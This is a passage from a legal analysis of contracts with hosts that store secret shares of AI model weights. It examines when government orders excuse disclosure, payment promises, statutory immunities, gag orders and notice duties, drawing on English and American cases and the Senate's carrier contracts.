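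A host could make the same mistake with a share. Suppose the owner ends the contract in March and the host must delete its share within thirty days. If the host forgets and a warrant arrives in June, the host still has a share to hand over only because it broke its promise. The same would be true of a host that agreed to keep the share in Switzerland but left a backup in Virginia, where an American court could easily reach it.

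Foreseeability makes it harder for a host to be excused. American courts normally presume that a party accepted the risks it could foresee, because it could have asked for protection against them. A large cloud company receives so many secret demands that it can hardly call them unforeseeable. Section 264 of the Restatement helps the host by treating a government order as something the parties assumed would not happen, but the parties can agree otherwise.

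Whether a force majeure clause excuses the host also depends on its wording. The Fifth Circuit held in *Eastern* that an event the contract lists by name can excuse a party even if the parties foresaw it. A general phrase about causes beyond a party's control normally covers only unforeseen events, unless other evidence suggests that the parties meant more. A host is therefore safer with a clause that names government orders. An owner that wants the host to bear this risk should strike those words and state expressly that the host accepts it.

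A valid excuse covers only what the order makes unlawful. In Ralli Bros v Compania Naviera (1920), the leading English case on foreign illegality, a charterer had agreed to pay freight in Barcelona, and Spain then capped freight below the agreed rate. The Court of Appeal refused to make the charterer pay the excess, but the cap did not affect the rest. American sales law has a related rule, set out in the Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, that a seller who can still perform in part must allocate what it can produce among its customers.

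An order to copy one share does not end the host's duty to protect that share from everyone else. It also does not justify a lapse in storage or security. A gag order suspends any duty to notify the owner only while the gag lasts.

### How hard the host must try

Many force majeure clauses protect a party only if it could not have overcome the event by reasonable endeavours. The UK Supreme Court limited this requirement in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024). MUR had agreed to ship bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018, the US government imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made timely dollar payments difficult. MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any resulting loss, but MUR refused.

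The Supreme Court held unanimously that MUR could still rely on the clause. Reasonable endeavours are steps towards performing the contract as written, and a party does not have to accept a substitute unless the contract clearly requires it. The court also drew support from a 1963 case in which charterers were still protected from liability for a strike delay, even though they had not used a contractual option that would have avoided the delay.

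Suppose a contract requires the host to keep the share in London, and the owner, worried about a new British law, offers to pay for a move to Zurich. The host could decline and still claim force majeure if a British order arrived later. Giving the host an option to move the share might not help either, so the contract should require the host to move it if specified events occur that the owner can observe.

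A court challenge is different, because a host that wins can keep the share secret exactly as the contract requires. An owner could therefore argue that reasonable endeavours include contesting a doubtful order, although *RTI* did not decide that point.

*Celestial* gives some idea of what an English court might expect. UniCredit's London branch had guaranteed payment to aircraft leasing companies under letters of credit issued by Sberbank, a Russian bank. The aircraft were for use in Russia. When the leasing companies demanded payment in dollars in 2022, UniCredit argued that British and American sanctions prevented it from paying. The Court of Appeal held that UniCredit could not rely on the American sanctions unless it had made reasonable efforts to obtain an American licence or could prove that such efforts would have failed. A reasonable belief that the authorities would refuse a licence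 is not enough.

UniCredit did apply, but its application focused on receiving money from Sberbank, which was by then under heavier sanctions, rather than on its duty to pay the leasing companies. The court found that this fell short of reasonable efforts. A host that files a short objection only as a formality could fail in the same way.

The host does not have to take steps that would be futile, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Finds UK Broker Did Not Breach Contract By Refusing To* (2026) reports on Beneathco v R.J. O'Brien, in which a London broker refused to send about $16.5 million to an oil trader under American sanctions. The broker won because the trader's instructions went beyond what the contract required. The judge also considered, without having to decide, whether the broker should have sought an American licence. The broker had not sought one itself, but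 no licence could have arrived in time for the first instruction, and the American policy of "maximum pressure" on Iran made one very unlikely for the second.

American law probably demands less of the host. In *Eastern*, the Fifth Circuit endorsed an older decision that a party need not resist a government requisition in order to be excused. The official commentary on section 264 of the Restatement is slightly stricter. Under it, the order need not be valid, but the party should act in good faith and, where appropriate, try to avoid the order's application.

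### When another country gives the order

American and English law differ most when the order comes from a foreign government. Section 264 and the Uniform Commercial Code treat foreign orders like domestic ones, which the treatise *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)* calls an expansion of the older common law. If New York law governs the contract, a host in London that obeys a British warrant should have much the same excuse as a host in Virginia that obeys an American one.

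An English court normally ignores foreign illegality when it enforces a contract under English law. The exception, known as the Ralli Bros principle, applies when performance requires an act in a place where that act is unlawful.

Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust (1989) shows how narrow this exception can be. The Libyan bank had almost $300 million in an account at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. According to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, Bankers Trust refused to pay after a presidential order of January 8, 1986 purported to freeze the Libyan government's property. The Libyan bank had demanded cash in London as an alternative to a banker's draft. Nobody argued that delivering cash there would involve an illegal act in New York, so the judge held Bankers Trust liable even though its own government had forbidden the payment.

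The Court of Appeal in *Celestial* read that decision as depending on the customer's contractual right to cash. If a contract allows only a dollar transfer, and the transfer must pass through an American bank, American law could matter. Whose law can excuse a breach therefore depends partly on the contract's terms.

The High Court narrowed the principle further in *Litasco*. The Mauritanian bank said it had no offices abroad and could send money only by giving an instruction in Mauritania, which the court orders forbade. The court held that the place of performance was Switzerland, where Litasco was to receive the money, and that the steps the bank had to take at home to prepare the payment did not count. It also held that the Ralli Bros principle covers foreign legislation and regulation but not foreign court orders, whose effect depends on the separate rules for recognising foreign judgments.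 Litasco had not accepted the Mauritanian courts' jurisdiction, so the orders in the civil case did not bind it.

These rulings could make an American host liable for obeying an American court. Suppose the host stores a share in London under an English-law contract, and an American judge orders it to produce the share. Keeping the share secret in London breaks no British law, so an English court might award damages against the host for obeying, even though the American court could punish it for refusing. The owner will not have accepted the American court's jurisdiction either, since it does not know about the proceedings.

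The host still has some arguments. A deputy judge decided *Litasco* without a full trial, and a higher court might disagree. The host could also argue that its duty to obey a warrant comes from the statute behind the warrant. In another 2025 case, *EuroChem v Société Générale*, a Russian company and its Swiss parent claimed €212 million from two banks under English-law bonds, although EU sanctions forbade payment. The High Court ruled for the banks, mainly because they were to perform inside the EU. It added that it would refuse to enforce a contract, on grounds of public policy, if this required a sufficiently serious breach of foreign law. The banks' staff could have gone to prison for paying. Ostendorf argues that this second ground is hard to reconcile with *Celestial*, but a host whose employees faced prison would certainly rely on it.

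None of these cases concerned a promise to keep something secret. A payment happens in a particular place, whereas a host must refrain from disclosing a share everywhere. An English court would have to decide where the host performs that duty, if it performs it anywhere in particular. A contract that names the place where the host must keep the share makes this easier to answer. On the assumption that a court would use the place of storage, the likely results are:

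| Law governing the contract | Share stored in | Order | Does the host have an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Virginia | American warrant | Yes |
| New York | London | British warrant | Yes |
| English | London | British warrant | Yes |
| English | London | American warrant | Probably not |
| English | Virginia | American warrant | Uncertain, because *Litasco* excludes foreign court orders |
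| English | Shanghai | Request under China's intelligence law | Possibly, because the duty comes from legislation |

English law therefore looks attractive to an owner whose hosts answer to foreign governments. But the owner may not keep this advantage for long. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Limitations to Ralli Bros rule on illegality at place of performance* (2025) advises companies not to rely on the Ralli Bros principle alone and to state the effect of foreign illegality in their contracts, and a careful host will ask for such a clause.

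### Four hosts put to the test

Four hypothetical hosts each hold one share of a 2-of-3 split in Virginia. New York law governs their contracts, which promise confidentiality with no exception for government orders.

#### A host that obeys a court order

This host receives a warrant, checks it with its lawyers and produces the one file the warrant names. It has a strong excuse under section 264. The excuse should hold even if a higher court later finds the warrant invalid, so long as the host acted in good faith. The owner's position is better only if English law governs the contract, and even then the outcome is doubtful. The host must still protect its own copy of the share.

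#### A host that volunteers after a phone call

In this case, an FBI agent calls, says the matter is urgent and asks for the share, and the host sends it the same afternoon. The host will cite *Eastern*, but it needs to show that the government could have compelled it, and a judge who has not yet seen the evidence would have to approve a warrant. The Stored Communications Act also generally forbids companies that serve the public from disclosing contents voluntarily, with exceptions such as emergencies that endanger life. Without such an emergency, the host has probably breached the contract, and if the Act covers the host, it may also have broken the law.

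The host's case would be stronger if the agent had said that a signed warrant was on its way. The host might then compare itself to the shipowner who was excused for turning back before war broke out, although a ship that waits for war risks capture and the host could have waited a few hours for the warrant without real harm.

The result could also change with the contract's wording. An exception for any "law enforcement request" would cover the call. An owner should insist that the exception apply only to a written order that the host has a legal duty to obey.

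#### A host that hands over more than the order requires

A warrant requires the host to disclose the current share. To save time, the host copies the owner's entire account. The account also contains an older share, which the host should have deleted at the last refresh, and emails that identify the other two hosts. The warrant excuses only the disclosure of the current share.

The surplus may do more damage than the share itself. Two old shares from the same period can still be combined to recover the weights, which the refresh did not change. If the government already has another host's share from that period, the host's carelessness gives it the second. The government can also learn from the emails where to send its next warrant. The host might say that it honestly misread the warrant, and a court could be sympathetic if the wording was unclear, but the host would find it harder to explain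 why it still had the old share.

#### A host that never contests a weak order

The last host receives a subpoena for the share. Its lawyers know that large providers usually insist on a warrant, but the host complies because a challenge would cost money and annoy a government that is also a customer.

The Fifth Circuit refused to require resistance in *Eastern*, which favours the host, but the suppliers in that case faced officials who could have overruled any objection at once. This host had a well-known objection with a good chance of success, so it would find it harder to claim that it tried in good faith to avoid the order where that was appropriate. The result under New York law could go either way. An English court would be more demanding if it applied the reasoning in *Celestial* to court challenges as well as licences. The host would then have to prove that it made a reasonable effort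 to resist, or that any such effort would have failed. An owner can avoid much of this argument by writing a duty to contest doubtful orders into the contract.

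## Whether a host can promise to pay even if it was compelled

A government order can excuse a host from keeping its share secret, but an owner can also ask the host to promise to pay an agreed sum if a government obtains the share. The host can keep this promise while obeying the order. It owes the sum even if it did nothing wrong, much as an insurer pays for a fire it did not start.

### Why a court might enforce the promise

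The best American support for such a term is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. In 1988 the federal fund that insured deposits at savings institutions, or thrifts, was insolvent by more than $50 billion and could not afford to close every failing thrift. Regulators encouraged healthier companies to take them over, and in return let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill", an accounting entry for the amount by which a failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets, towards the capital reserves required by law. Winstar, one of three companies in the case, took over a thrift with a tangible net worth of minus $6.7 million under an agreement that allowed it to write off the goodwill over 35 years.

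In 1989 Congress ordered regulators to stop counting goodwill as capital, with a partial phase-out until 1995. The regulators could no longer keep their promise, and they seized and liquidated Winstar's thrift for breaking the new capital rules. The court held the government liable for damages.

Justice David Souter read the agreements as promises to insure the companies against a change in the law. He compared them to Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a promise that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can make it rain, but a person can agree to bear the risk that it stays dry. Souter also quoted the official commentary on section 264 of the Restatement, which excuses a host for obeying an order. Under that commentary, a party can accept a duty that survives government action, and courts usually read such an agreement as one "to pay damages if performance is prevented", not as a promise to break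 the law.

Only four of the nine justices supported that passage, and the government itself had made the promise. But Souter applied the ordinary rules for private contracts, and the rain example fits a host even better than a government, because a host has no control over the orders it receives. According to the summary that the Supreme Court (1996) published with the decision, a party seeking to be excused must show that the change in law was contrary to a basic assumption of the contract. A host can hardly show this if its contract names government orders and sets a payment for them.

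The companies in *Winstar* had to piece together the government's promises from letters, resolutions and accounting clauses. An owner should have the host state in one place that it will pay, how much it will pay, and that neither a lawful order nor the force majeure clause cancels the debt. CoreWeave's force majeure clause already makes an exception for payment obligations. Hosting contracts commonly cap the host's total liability, so the payment may need an exception from the cap.

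### How much the host can promise

A court can still refuse to enforce the promise on public policy grounds. If a host had to pay $1 billion for producing one file under a valid warrant, a judge could reasonably see the term as a private fine for obeying the law. A payment closer to the owner's actual loss would look more like insurance.

The rules on penalties support the same conclusion. American courts enforce an agreed sum for a breach only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court made clear that this test applies only to sums due on a breach. A payment that falls due when a government obtains the share, whether or not the host broke the contract, should therefore fall outside the English test.

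Splitting the weights makes the owner's loss hard to estimate. If one share is taken, the owner may need to do little more than refresh the shares, but if enough are taken to reach the threshold, the whole model is no longer secret. A contract could set a modest sum for a single share and a far larger one for reaching the threshold. But the host's debt would then depend on events at another company, and many hosts would refuse or charge a lot for the risk.

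### Laws that protect hosts from being sued

Even a reasonable payment may be impossible to collect, because Congress has protected companies that obey surveillance orders. Section 2703(e) of the Stored Communications Act (U.S. Code, 2018) bars any lawsuit in any court against a provider "for providing information, facilities, or assistance" in accordance with a warrant, subpoena or similar authority. Section 2707(e) (*Civil action*, U.S. Code, 2019) makes good-faith reliance on such authority a complete defense to a civil action under the Act "or any other law".

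The host would argue that these words plainly cover a payment promise. Contract law is another law, a claim for money is a cause of action, and the host would owe nothing if it had not provided the share. Congress presumably wanted companies to comply without worrying about lawsuits. If a contract term could bring that worry back, every large customer would ask for one.

The owner would answer that it accepts the disclosure as lawful and is suing over an unpaid debt. The warrant required the host to produce a file but did not require it to withhold payment, so the host did not rely on the warrant when it refused to pay. If an insurance company had made the same promise, a claim against it would clearly not be a claim "for providing information", and the host has acted as its own insurer. Congress also used wider language in FISA, where one definition covers suits for money "related to the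 provision of such assistance". Companies can also usually give up legal protections that exist for their own benefit.

No published decision appears to settle the question. If the money is due because the host obeyed a warrant, the host probably has the better argument that it need not pay. The phrase "any other law" is hard to read narrowly, and the protection also benefits investigators, so a court might not let the host waive it. The owner would do better with a promise from a separate insurer.

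Section 2703(e) protects providers of a "wire or electronic communication service" but does not mention remote computing services, although the next subsection, on preserving evidence, covers both. A host that only stores a share is more naturally a remote computing service. The owner could argue that Congress left such hosts unprotected, but would have to overcome section 2707(e), which is not limited to communication services.

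Both sections restrict lawsuits against the host, but neither requires the owner to pay out money it already holds. The owner could withhold a tenth of the hosting fee and release it some years later if no disclosure has been discovered. If the owner kept the money, the host would have to sue for it. A court might treat this as the same payment in another form, but the owner would at least not need a cause of action.

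#### Intelligence orders and the Defense Production Act

FISA gives the owner even less chance of making the host pay. A court must promptly dismiss a suit against any person "for providing assistance" to an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that the person acted under a FISA court order or a section 702 directive. The protection covers landlords and custodians, which would include a data centre. The judge must accept the certification unless it is not supported by substantial evidence.

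The attorney general can also certify that the person never provided the alleged assistance. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the evidence without the owner and may not reveal which ground the certification rests on. So an owner that sues on a suspicion and loses can't tell whether the government has its share.

The Congressional Research Service points out that section 702's liability protections continue to apply to directives still in force, even though the section has expired. Some commentators had thought providers might hesitate to cooperate for fear of lawsuits.

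The Defense Production Act has the broadest wording. Section 4557 of title 50 of the U.S. Code shields people from "damages or penalties" for anything they do or fail to do that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An owner could argue that an agreed payment is a debt, not damages or a penalty. The word "indirectly" makes that argument difficult, although the Act may not apply to a weight share at all.

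An owner might avoid these laws by suing abroad. FISA's rule expressly covers federal and state courts, and it does not bind an English judge in the same way. If an English-law contract makes the money payable in London, paying it there breaks no English law. English courts normally ignore foreign illegality in that situation, so a payment promise could be easier to enforce in London than in New York.

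### Microsoft's promise to compensate users

The closest public example of a payment promise comes from a cloud company, Microsoft. In *New steps to defend your data* (2020), it made two commitments to business and public-sector customers that move data out of the European Union. Microsoft would challenge every government request for their data where it had a lawful basis to do so, and it would compensate these customers' users if it disclosed their data in response to a government request in violation of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

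An American order can require Microsoft to make a disclosure that the GDPR forbids, and Microsoft would then owe money for obeying. Its commitment is in that respect like the promise an owner of model weights wants from a host. But Microsoft owes nothing for a disclosure that the GDPR permits, and it pays the people whose personal data it disclosed. A weight share is not normally personal data, so an AI developer could not expect compensation for losing one.

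Microsoft's wording of the commitment also varies. In 2026, a Microsoft web page still stated it in much the same terms as the announcement. An undated Microsoft paper describes it more narrowly, as compensation if the company "were found to have disclosed data" in violation of the GDPR's rules on transfers. The contract terms that followed the announcement are narrower still, because they require a person seeking compensation to show that the disclosure happened, that it was the basis of an official proceeding against them, and that it caused them damage.

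No payment under this commitment has become public. Someone who doesn't know about a secret order can't prove any of these things, and a court or regulator is unlikely to make a finding about it. An owner should instead require the host to report the disclosure and pay as soon as the law allows.

### Why the payment rarely changes a compelled host's decision

A government can normally make disobedience more expensive than any sum a host would agree to pay. In 2008 Yahoo resisted directives under the surveillance law that preceded section 702, lost in the FISA court and prepared to appeal. The Justice Department, in its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008), asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 for each further day of delay, with the fine doubling every week. The fine would apply only if the court refused to suspend its order during the appeal and Yahoo then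 failed to start complying within 24 hours. Yahoo never had to pay. According to the NZ Herald, it began handing over data while it continued the appeal, which it lost.

On those terms, the minimum fines would have grown as follows:

| Week | Fine per day | Total by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $5.25 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $12.25 million |
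| 4 | $2 million | $26.25 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $54.25 million |
| 6 | $8 million | $110.25 million |
| 10 | $128 million | $1.79 billion |

Suppose a host must pay the owner $100 million if it discloses its share. The fines would exceed that sum on day 41. Raising the payment to $1 billion would delay that until day 64, giving the owner about three more weeks.

Even those three weeks are doubtful, because a host that gives in on day 41 owes the fines to the court as well as the $100 million to the owner. If it expects to lose in the end, it avoids the fines by complying on the first day.

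Courts can also raise fines much faster. In the dispute over Donald Trump's account, the judge gave Twitter a deadline in February 2023, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day it was late, doubling every day after that. Twitter finished complying a little more than two days late and owed $350,000. The D.C. Circuit upheld the fine in the same ruling that upheld the gag. At that rate, the total would pass $100 million on the eleventh day.

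### What the payment can still influence

A host can contest an order in court without disobeying it, and a promise to pay for disclosure gives it more reason to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a challenge costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of defeating the order. A host that owes nothing for disclosure has little reason to spend the money, but if it would owe $100 million, the challenge reduces its expected payment by $5 million.

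The owner could also fund the challenge in advance by setting aside part of the hosting fee in a reserve that the host may spend only on contesting government demands. The owner should not ask to see the accounts while a gag might be in force, since a bill from a surveillance lawyer would reveal the order.

The promise is most useful against a host that helps voluntarily. If an agent phones to ask for the share, the host can refuse without risking a contempt fine. If it agrees, it has no warrant or subpoena to give it immunity, although it might have a defense in a genuine emergency. Where the Stored Communications Act covers the host, the owner also has a statutory claim for a knowing or intentional violation. The minimum award is only $1,000, and the actual loss from one share could be hard to prove, so an agreed sum gives the host a much clearer reason to ask for a court order.

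A payment promise can also affect where the host keeps the share. If the payment is $100 million, a 1% annual chance of a government order costs the host an average of $1 million a year, while a 0.1% chance costs it $100,000. The host so has a reason to prefer the safer country or charge more for the riskier one. Large cloud companies know far better than their customers how many demands they receive in each country, so an owner can learn about the risk from the prices they quote. The owner still needs to require different countries for different hosts, because otherwise they might all choose the same safe one.

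### Paying after the gag ends

If the host pays as soon as it discloses the share, the owner will know why. A court could treat the payment as a breach of the gag, particularly if the parties intended it as a signal, as Israel reportedly did with payments under its Project Nimbus cloud contract. The safer course is to make the payment due, with interest, a fixed time after the host may lawfully reveal the order.

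The wait could be very long. Yahoo's lawyers were originally told they could not discuss their case for 25 years, according to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. The Justice Department had marked its contempt motion for declassification in May 2033, although the government released it in September 2014. A host could go bankrupt during such a wait, so the owner may want a bank guarantee or an insurance policy to back the promise.

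The owner might also run out of time to sue. In New York, most contract claims expire six years after the breach, even if the victim didn't know about it. Yahoo began handing over data in 2008, more than six years before the papers were released. A customer with a New York contract who first learned of a disclosure from those papers would probably have been too late to sue for breach of confidentiality.

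Deferring the payment can delay the start of the time limit for suing, because the host does not break its promise to pay until the money is due. But the contract has to make the payment a separate debt. In *ACE Securities v DB Structured Products* (2015), a company had sold mortgage loans and promised to cure or buy back any that did not match its description. New York's highest court treated the buy-back as a remedy for the original misdescription, so the six-year limit started when the company described the loans, not when it refused to buy them back. In a 2018 case, the same court refused to enforce a clause meant to postpone the start of the limit. If the contract describes the host's payment as compensation for a breach of confidentiality, the owner could run out of time to sue in the same way.

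The time limit under the Stored Communications Act is better suited to secret disclosures, because the two years run from when the owner discovered the violation or had a reasonable opportunity to do so. But a claim under the Act fails against a host that obeyed a valid order. English law also allows six years for an ordinary contract claim, and postpones the start if the defendant deliberately concealed the relevant facts, though a host would argue that a gag left it no choice but to stay silent. If the parties sign the contract as a deed, the English period is twelve years, which is still less than half the time that Yahoo's lawyers expected to wait.

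## Duties to notify the owner under a gag order

An owner can sue, contest a demand or refresh its shares only if it finds out that something has happened. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, each company need only try to warn the other "to the extent legally permitted". An owner of weight shares should ask for a more detailed clause, because a gag order prevents a host from taking some useful actions but not others.

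### Five duties and what a gag does to each

| Duty | What the host promises | Effect of a gag |
|---|---|---|
| Notify at once | To tell the owner about a demand before obeying it | Suspends the duty |
| Notify when lawful | To tell the owner as soon as the gag ends | Delays the duty |
| Redirect | To ask the authority to go to the owner instead | Normally none |
| Contest the gag | To ask a court to lift or narrow it | None |
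| Report in aggregate | To give regular counts of the demands it receives | Depends on the law and on how many customers the host has |

The duty to notify at once matters most when no gag order is in force. Prosecutors can serve a subpoena first and ask for secrecy later, so the contract should require the host to tell the owner of a demand within one business day rather than within a "reasonable time".

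A host under a gag order can still ask the authority to go to the owner instead, because the request reaches only officials who already know about the demand. Microsoft promises in its standard data protection terms to try to redirect law enforcement agencies to the customer. An American host can also cite Justice Department guidance, which favors going to a business customer directly. Asking takes little more than an email, though it will usually fail if the owner is a suspect.

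A challenge to the gag likewise involves only the host, the government and a court. The contract should treat it separately from a challenge to the demand for the share, and should specify who pays for each challenge, whether the host must appeal if it loses, and whether it must ask the court to suspend disclosure in the meantime. The host can get such a delay only if it asks, though Twitter asked for one in 2023 and did not get it.

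Published counts of demands are of limited use to owners. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 lets companies report the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands, the narrowest of which starts at 0–99, so a host would publish "0–99" whether it received one order in a year or none. These bands do not apply to ordinary criminal demands, but a count of those can reveal too much when a host has few customers. A cloud company with a million customers can report 500 gagged warrants without revealing anything about any one customer, but if a host with three customers reports one, each has good reason to worry, and a court might see the report as a breach of the gag.

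### What "to the extent permitted by law" leaves

Many hosting contracts contain this phrase or something close to it. A host that stays silent under a valid gag order does not breach such a term, so it doesn't need the excuse of illegality. But the phrase still leaves the owner with some rights.

The host must notify the owner if officials have asked it to keep quiet but have not ordered it to. In 2020 and early 2021, the Justice Department demanded phone records of journalists at The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN while investigating leaks. Its letters asked the phone companies not to reveal the demands, but it never sought a gag order. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the companies apparently told none of the three news organizations. One prosecutor later explained that the department had not sought gag orders because such companies "typically do not notify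 subscribers when their records are sought". A host that had promised notice to the extent permitted by law would have breached its contract by staying silent in the same situation.

The word "extent" also suggests that the host must disclose whatever the gag does not cover. If a gag covers the name of the investigation but not the existence of a subpoena, the host should disclose the subpoena. Gags under section 2705(b) normally cover the existence of the demand, so this duty will seldom help an American owner.

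The phrase is vague about what happens when a gag expires. A host could argue that it only had to give notice when the demand arrived, and that the law forbade notice then. The owner should add that the duty revives when the prohibition ends, and require the host to record and monitor that date. The contract should also specify which laws can excuse silence. Otherwise, a host with a small office in Shanghai could cite Chinese secrecy rules to withhold notice about a share it keeps in Zurich. A safer wording would excuse silence only if notice would break a binding law or order that applies to the host's handling of that share.

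### European rules on notice

The European Commission's standard contractual clauses contain a much fuller set of duties. Companies use these terms, which the Commission adopted in 2021, to send personal data out of the EU. An owner of weights does not normally have to use them, but it can copy clause 15 into its own contract. Under that clause, the company receiving the data must:

- promptly tell the sender about a legally binding government request, including what data the authority wants, its legal basis and the response
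- use its best efforts to obtain a waiver if the law forbids notice, and keep a record of those efforts
- send the sender regular information about the requests it receives, where the law allows
- review whether each request is lawful, and challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it is not
- ask for a suspension while the court decides, and disclose nothing until procedural rules require it
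- disclose as little as a reasonable reading of the request permits

Redirection is the only one of the five duties missing from this list. The record of best efforts is a good idea because it gives the owner evidence of whether the host made a serious application or sent a token letter, although the host can't show it until the gag ends.

Clause 16 adds that the recipient must promptly tell the sender if it cannot comply with the clauses, "for whatever reason", and clause 15 preserves this duty. A host might therefore send a one-line notice of non-compliance that does not mention any government. This would be risky in the United States, because if a government order were the only likely reason for such a notice, both the owner and a judge would understand that the host had received one.

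#### The Data Act

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act fits weight shares better because it covers non-personal data. Since September 2025, it has required cloud companies that hold such data in the EU to take adequate measures, including contractual ones, to prevent governments outside the EU from accessing it where that would conflict with EU or national law. The Act's preamble mentions trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality among the interests that such access could harm, so a strict confidentiality clause may help the host show a conflict.

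A foreign order is enforceable under article 32 only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. If there is no agreement and obeying would risk a conflict with European law, the host may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and to give reasons, a court there can review the host's objection, and that court has the power to take account of the interests that European law protects.

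The host must also tell its customer about a foreign request before complying with it. If the request serves law enforcement purposes, the host may stay silent for as long as necessary to keep the law enforcement activity effective. This exception applies even without a gag order, so a host could decide for itself to keep quiet about a warrant. A contract that excuses silence only under a binding gag order gives the owner more protection.

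Requests from intelligence agencies are harder, because intelligence gathering is arguably not law enforcement. If an American company stores a share in Frankfurt and receives a FISA order for it, European law could require the company to tell the owner while American law forbids it to. Most American hosts would probably obey the American order and accept the risk of a European fine, particularly since the European regulator is unlikely to find out. Article 32 also does not cover orders from French or German authorities, so an owner with hosts in both countries still needs its own notice terms.

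### The US Senate's contracts with telephone companies

The US Senate's contracts with phone carriers are the best public test of a notice duty. In December 2020 Congress provided that no court order or statute could bar a service provider from telling a Senate office about a demand for the office's data (2 U.S.C. § 6628). The Senate's Sergeant at Arms then updated its contracts with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to require this notice, as Wyden (2025) explained in a letter to other senators.

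Verizon's contract dated from May 22, 2022. On May 25, 2023, it received a subpoena from Jack Smith, the special counsel investigating Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The subpoena covered two Senate lines, Ted Cruz's and Lindsey Graham's. Verizon did not notify the Senate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Demands Answers from Telecom Companies* (2026), Verizon told committee staff that until February 2025 it could not tell whether a subpoena covered a congressional number.

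#### The gag and the missing process

Verizon gave the Senate two explanations for not telling members of Congress that Smith had subpoenaed their phone records. *Testimony of Chris Miller* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the subpoenas, which asked for four days of records for 12 telephone numbers. A judge had forbidden Verizon to reveal the subpoena to anyone. The subpoena also gave no names, and Verizon had no process for identifying numbers that belonged to members of Congress. Some of the 12 turned out to be members' official, campaign or personal lines.

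The gag order is a poor explanation for Verizon's failure to notify the Senate about the two official lines. The notice provision in section 6628, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2024, applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and despite any court order. Verizon was therefore free to tell the Senate about those lines, and its contract required it to. It stayed silent because nobody at Verizon knew whose numbers they were. The same section required courts to cancel or modify certain demands for Senate data if the Senate office objected promptly. It is not entirely clear that this covered a company hired through the Sergeant at Arms, but the two senators never had the chance to argue that it did.

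The gag was a much more serious obstacle for personal and campaign lines. The Senate's contract did not cover those lines, so their users would have had no contractual right to notice even if the database had been perfect.

Wyden's staff found that Verizon and the two other companies had failed to set up systems for the notices they had promised, and one of the three confirmed that it had disclosed Senate data without notice after its contract changed. Verizon handles more than 300,000 legal demands and urgent inquiries a year, so its staff were unlikely to recognize a senator's number without such a system. The failure was easy to miss because a customer that hears nothing normally assumes there have been no demands.

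A company that hosts weight shares will usually have fewer customers than Verizon, but a subpoena might still identify an account only by a number. The contract should require the host to flag the owner's accounts in the system its legal team uses. The owner can then test the system once a year with a mock demand. The test can go ahead even during a real gag order, because it reveals only whether the system works.

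#### AT&T's account

AT&T could do more when it recognized the customer. In *Testimony of David R. McAtee II*, McAtee (2026) told senators that every subpoena from Smith's office came with a gag order, and that none sought records from lines under the Senate contract. In May 2023, AT&T's lawyers noticed that one subpoena concerned the campaign accounts of two sitting members. They wrote to ask Smith's office how the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators' work, applied to the subpoena. The office did not reply or pursue the matter, and AT&T produced no records.

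AT&T did hand over the records sought by two subpoenas from January 2023. Each listed only the number of a personal account registered under a very common name, and AT&T did not realize that the subpoenas concerned members of Congress.

The May letter is a useful precedent for an owner. AT&T obeyed the gag and did not warn its customers, but it protected their records by asking the prosecutors a difficult question. Smith's office may have had other reasons to drop the subpoena, and an AI developer can't invoke the Speech or Debate Clause. Still, AT&T objects to demands fairly routinely. McAtee said its legal demands team rejects or does not answer, in whole or in part, about a third of the demands it receives.

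#### The right to sue that Congress repealed

Section 213 of the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, passed in November 2025 to end a government shutdown, strengthened section 6628. It let senators sue the United States for at least $500,000 per violation. It also applied back to January 2022, so senators could sue over Smith's subpoenas, as CBS News' *Shutdown deal lets senators sue for $500,000 over data seizures* pointed out. Each device, account, record, gag order and search counted as a separate violation. On a literal reading, a subpoena for two of a senator's phones, with a gag order, could cost the government $1.5 million.

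The House objected to the payments and voted unanimously in January 2026 to attach a repeal to a package of spending bills that the Senate could not easily reject, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators' Abilities to Sue*. The president signed the package on February 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law*, 2026).

Press coverage concentrated on the $500,000, but Congress repealed all of section 213. The current text and amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms* show that the 2020 rules are back in force:

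| | 2020 rules, in force again | Section 213, November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a gag bar notice to the Senate? | No | No, but a court could delay notice for renewable periods of 60 days if the senator was a target of the investigation |
| Must the provider give notice? | Only if its contract says so | Yes |
| Personal and campaign accounts | Not expressly covered | Covered once the Senate had identified them to the provider |
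| Immunity for giving notice | Not stated | Yes, from civil and criminal liability |
| Senators' right to sue | None under this section | $500,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |

Justice Connection objected in *Senate Provision on Phone Record Data Collection is Pure Grift* that even the stronger version put the duty to notify on service providers but made the government pay when they failed to do so. Verizon would have owed nothing under section 213 for staying silent. Justice Connection also doubted whether Congress could constitutionally protect companies that violate court orders.

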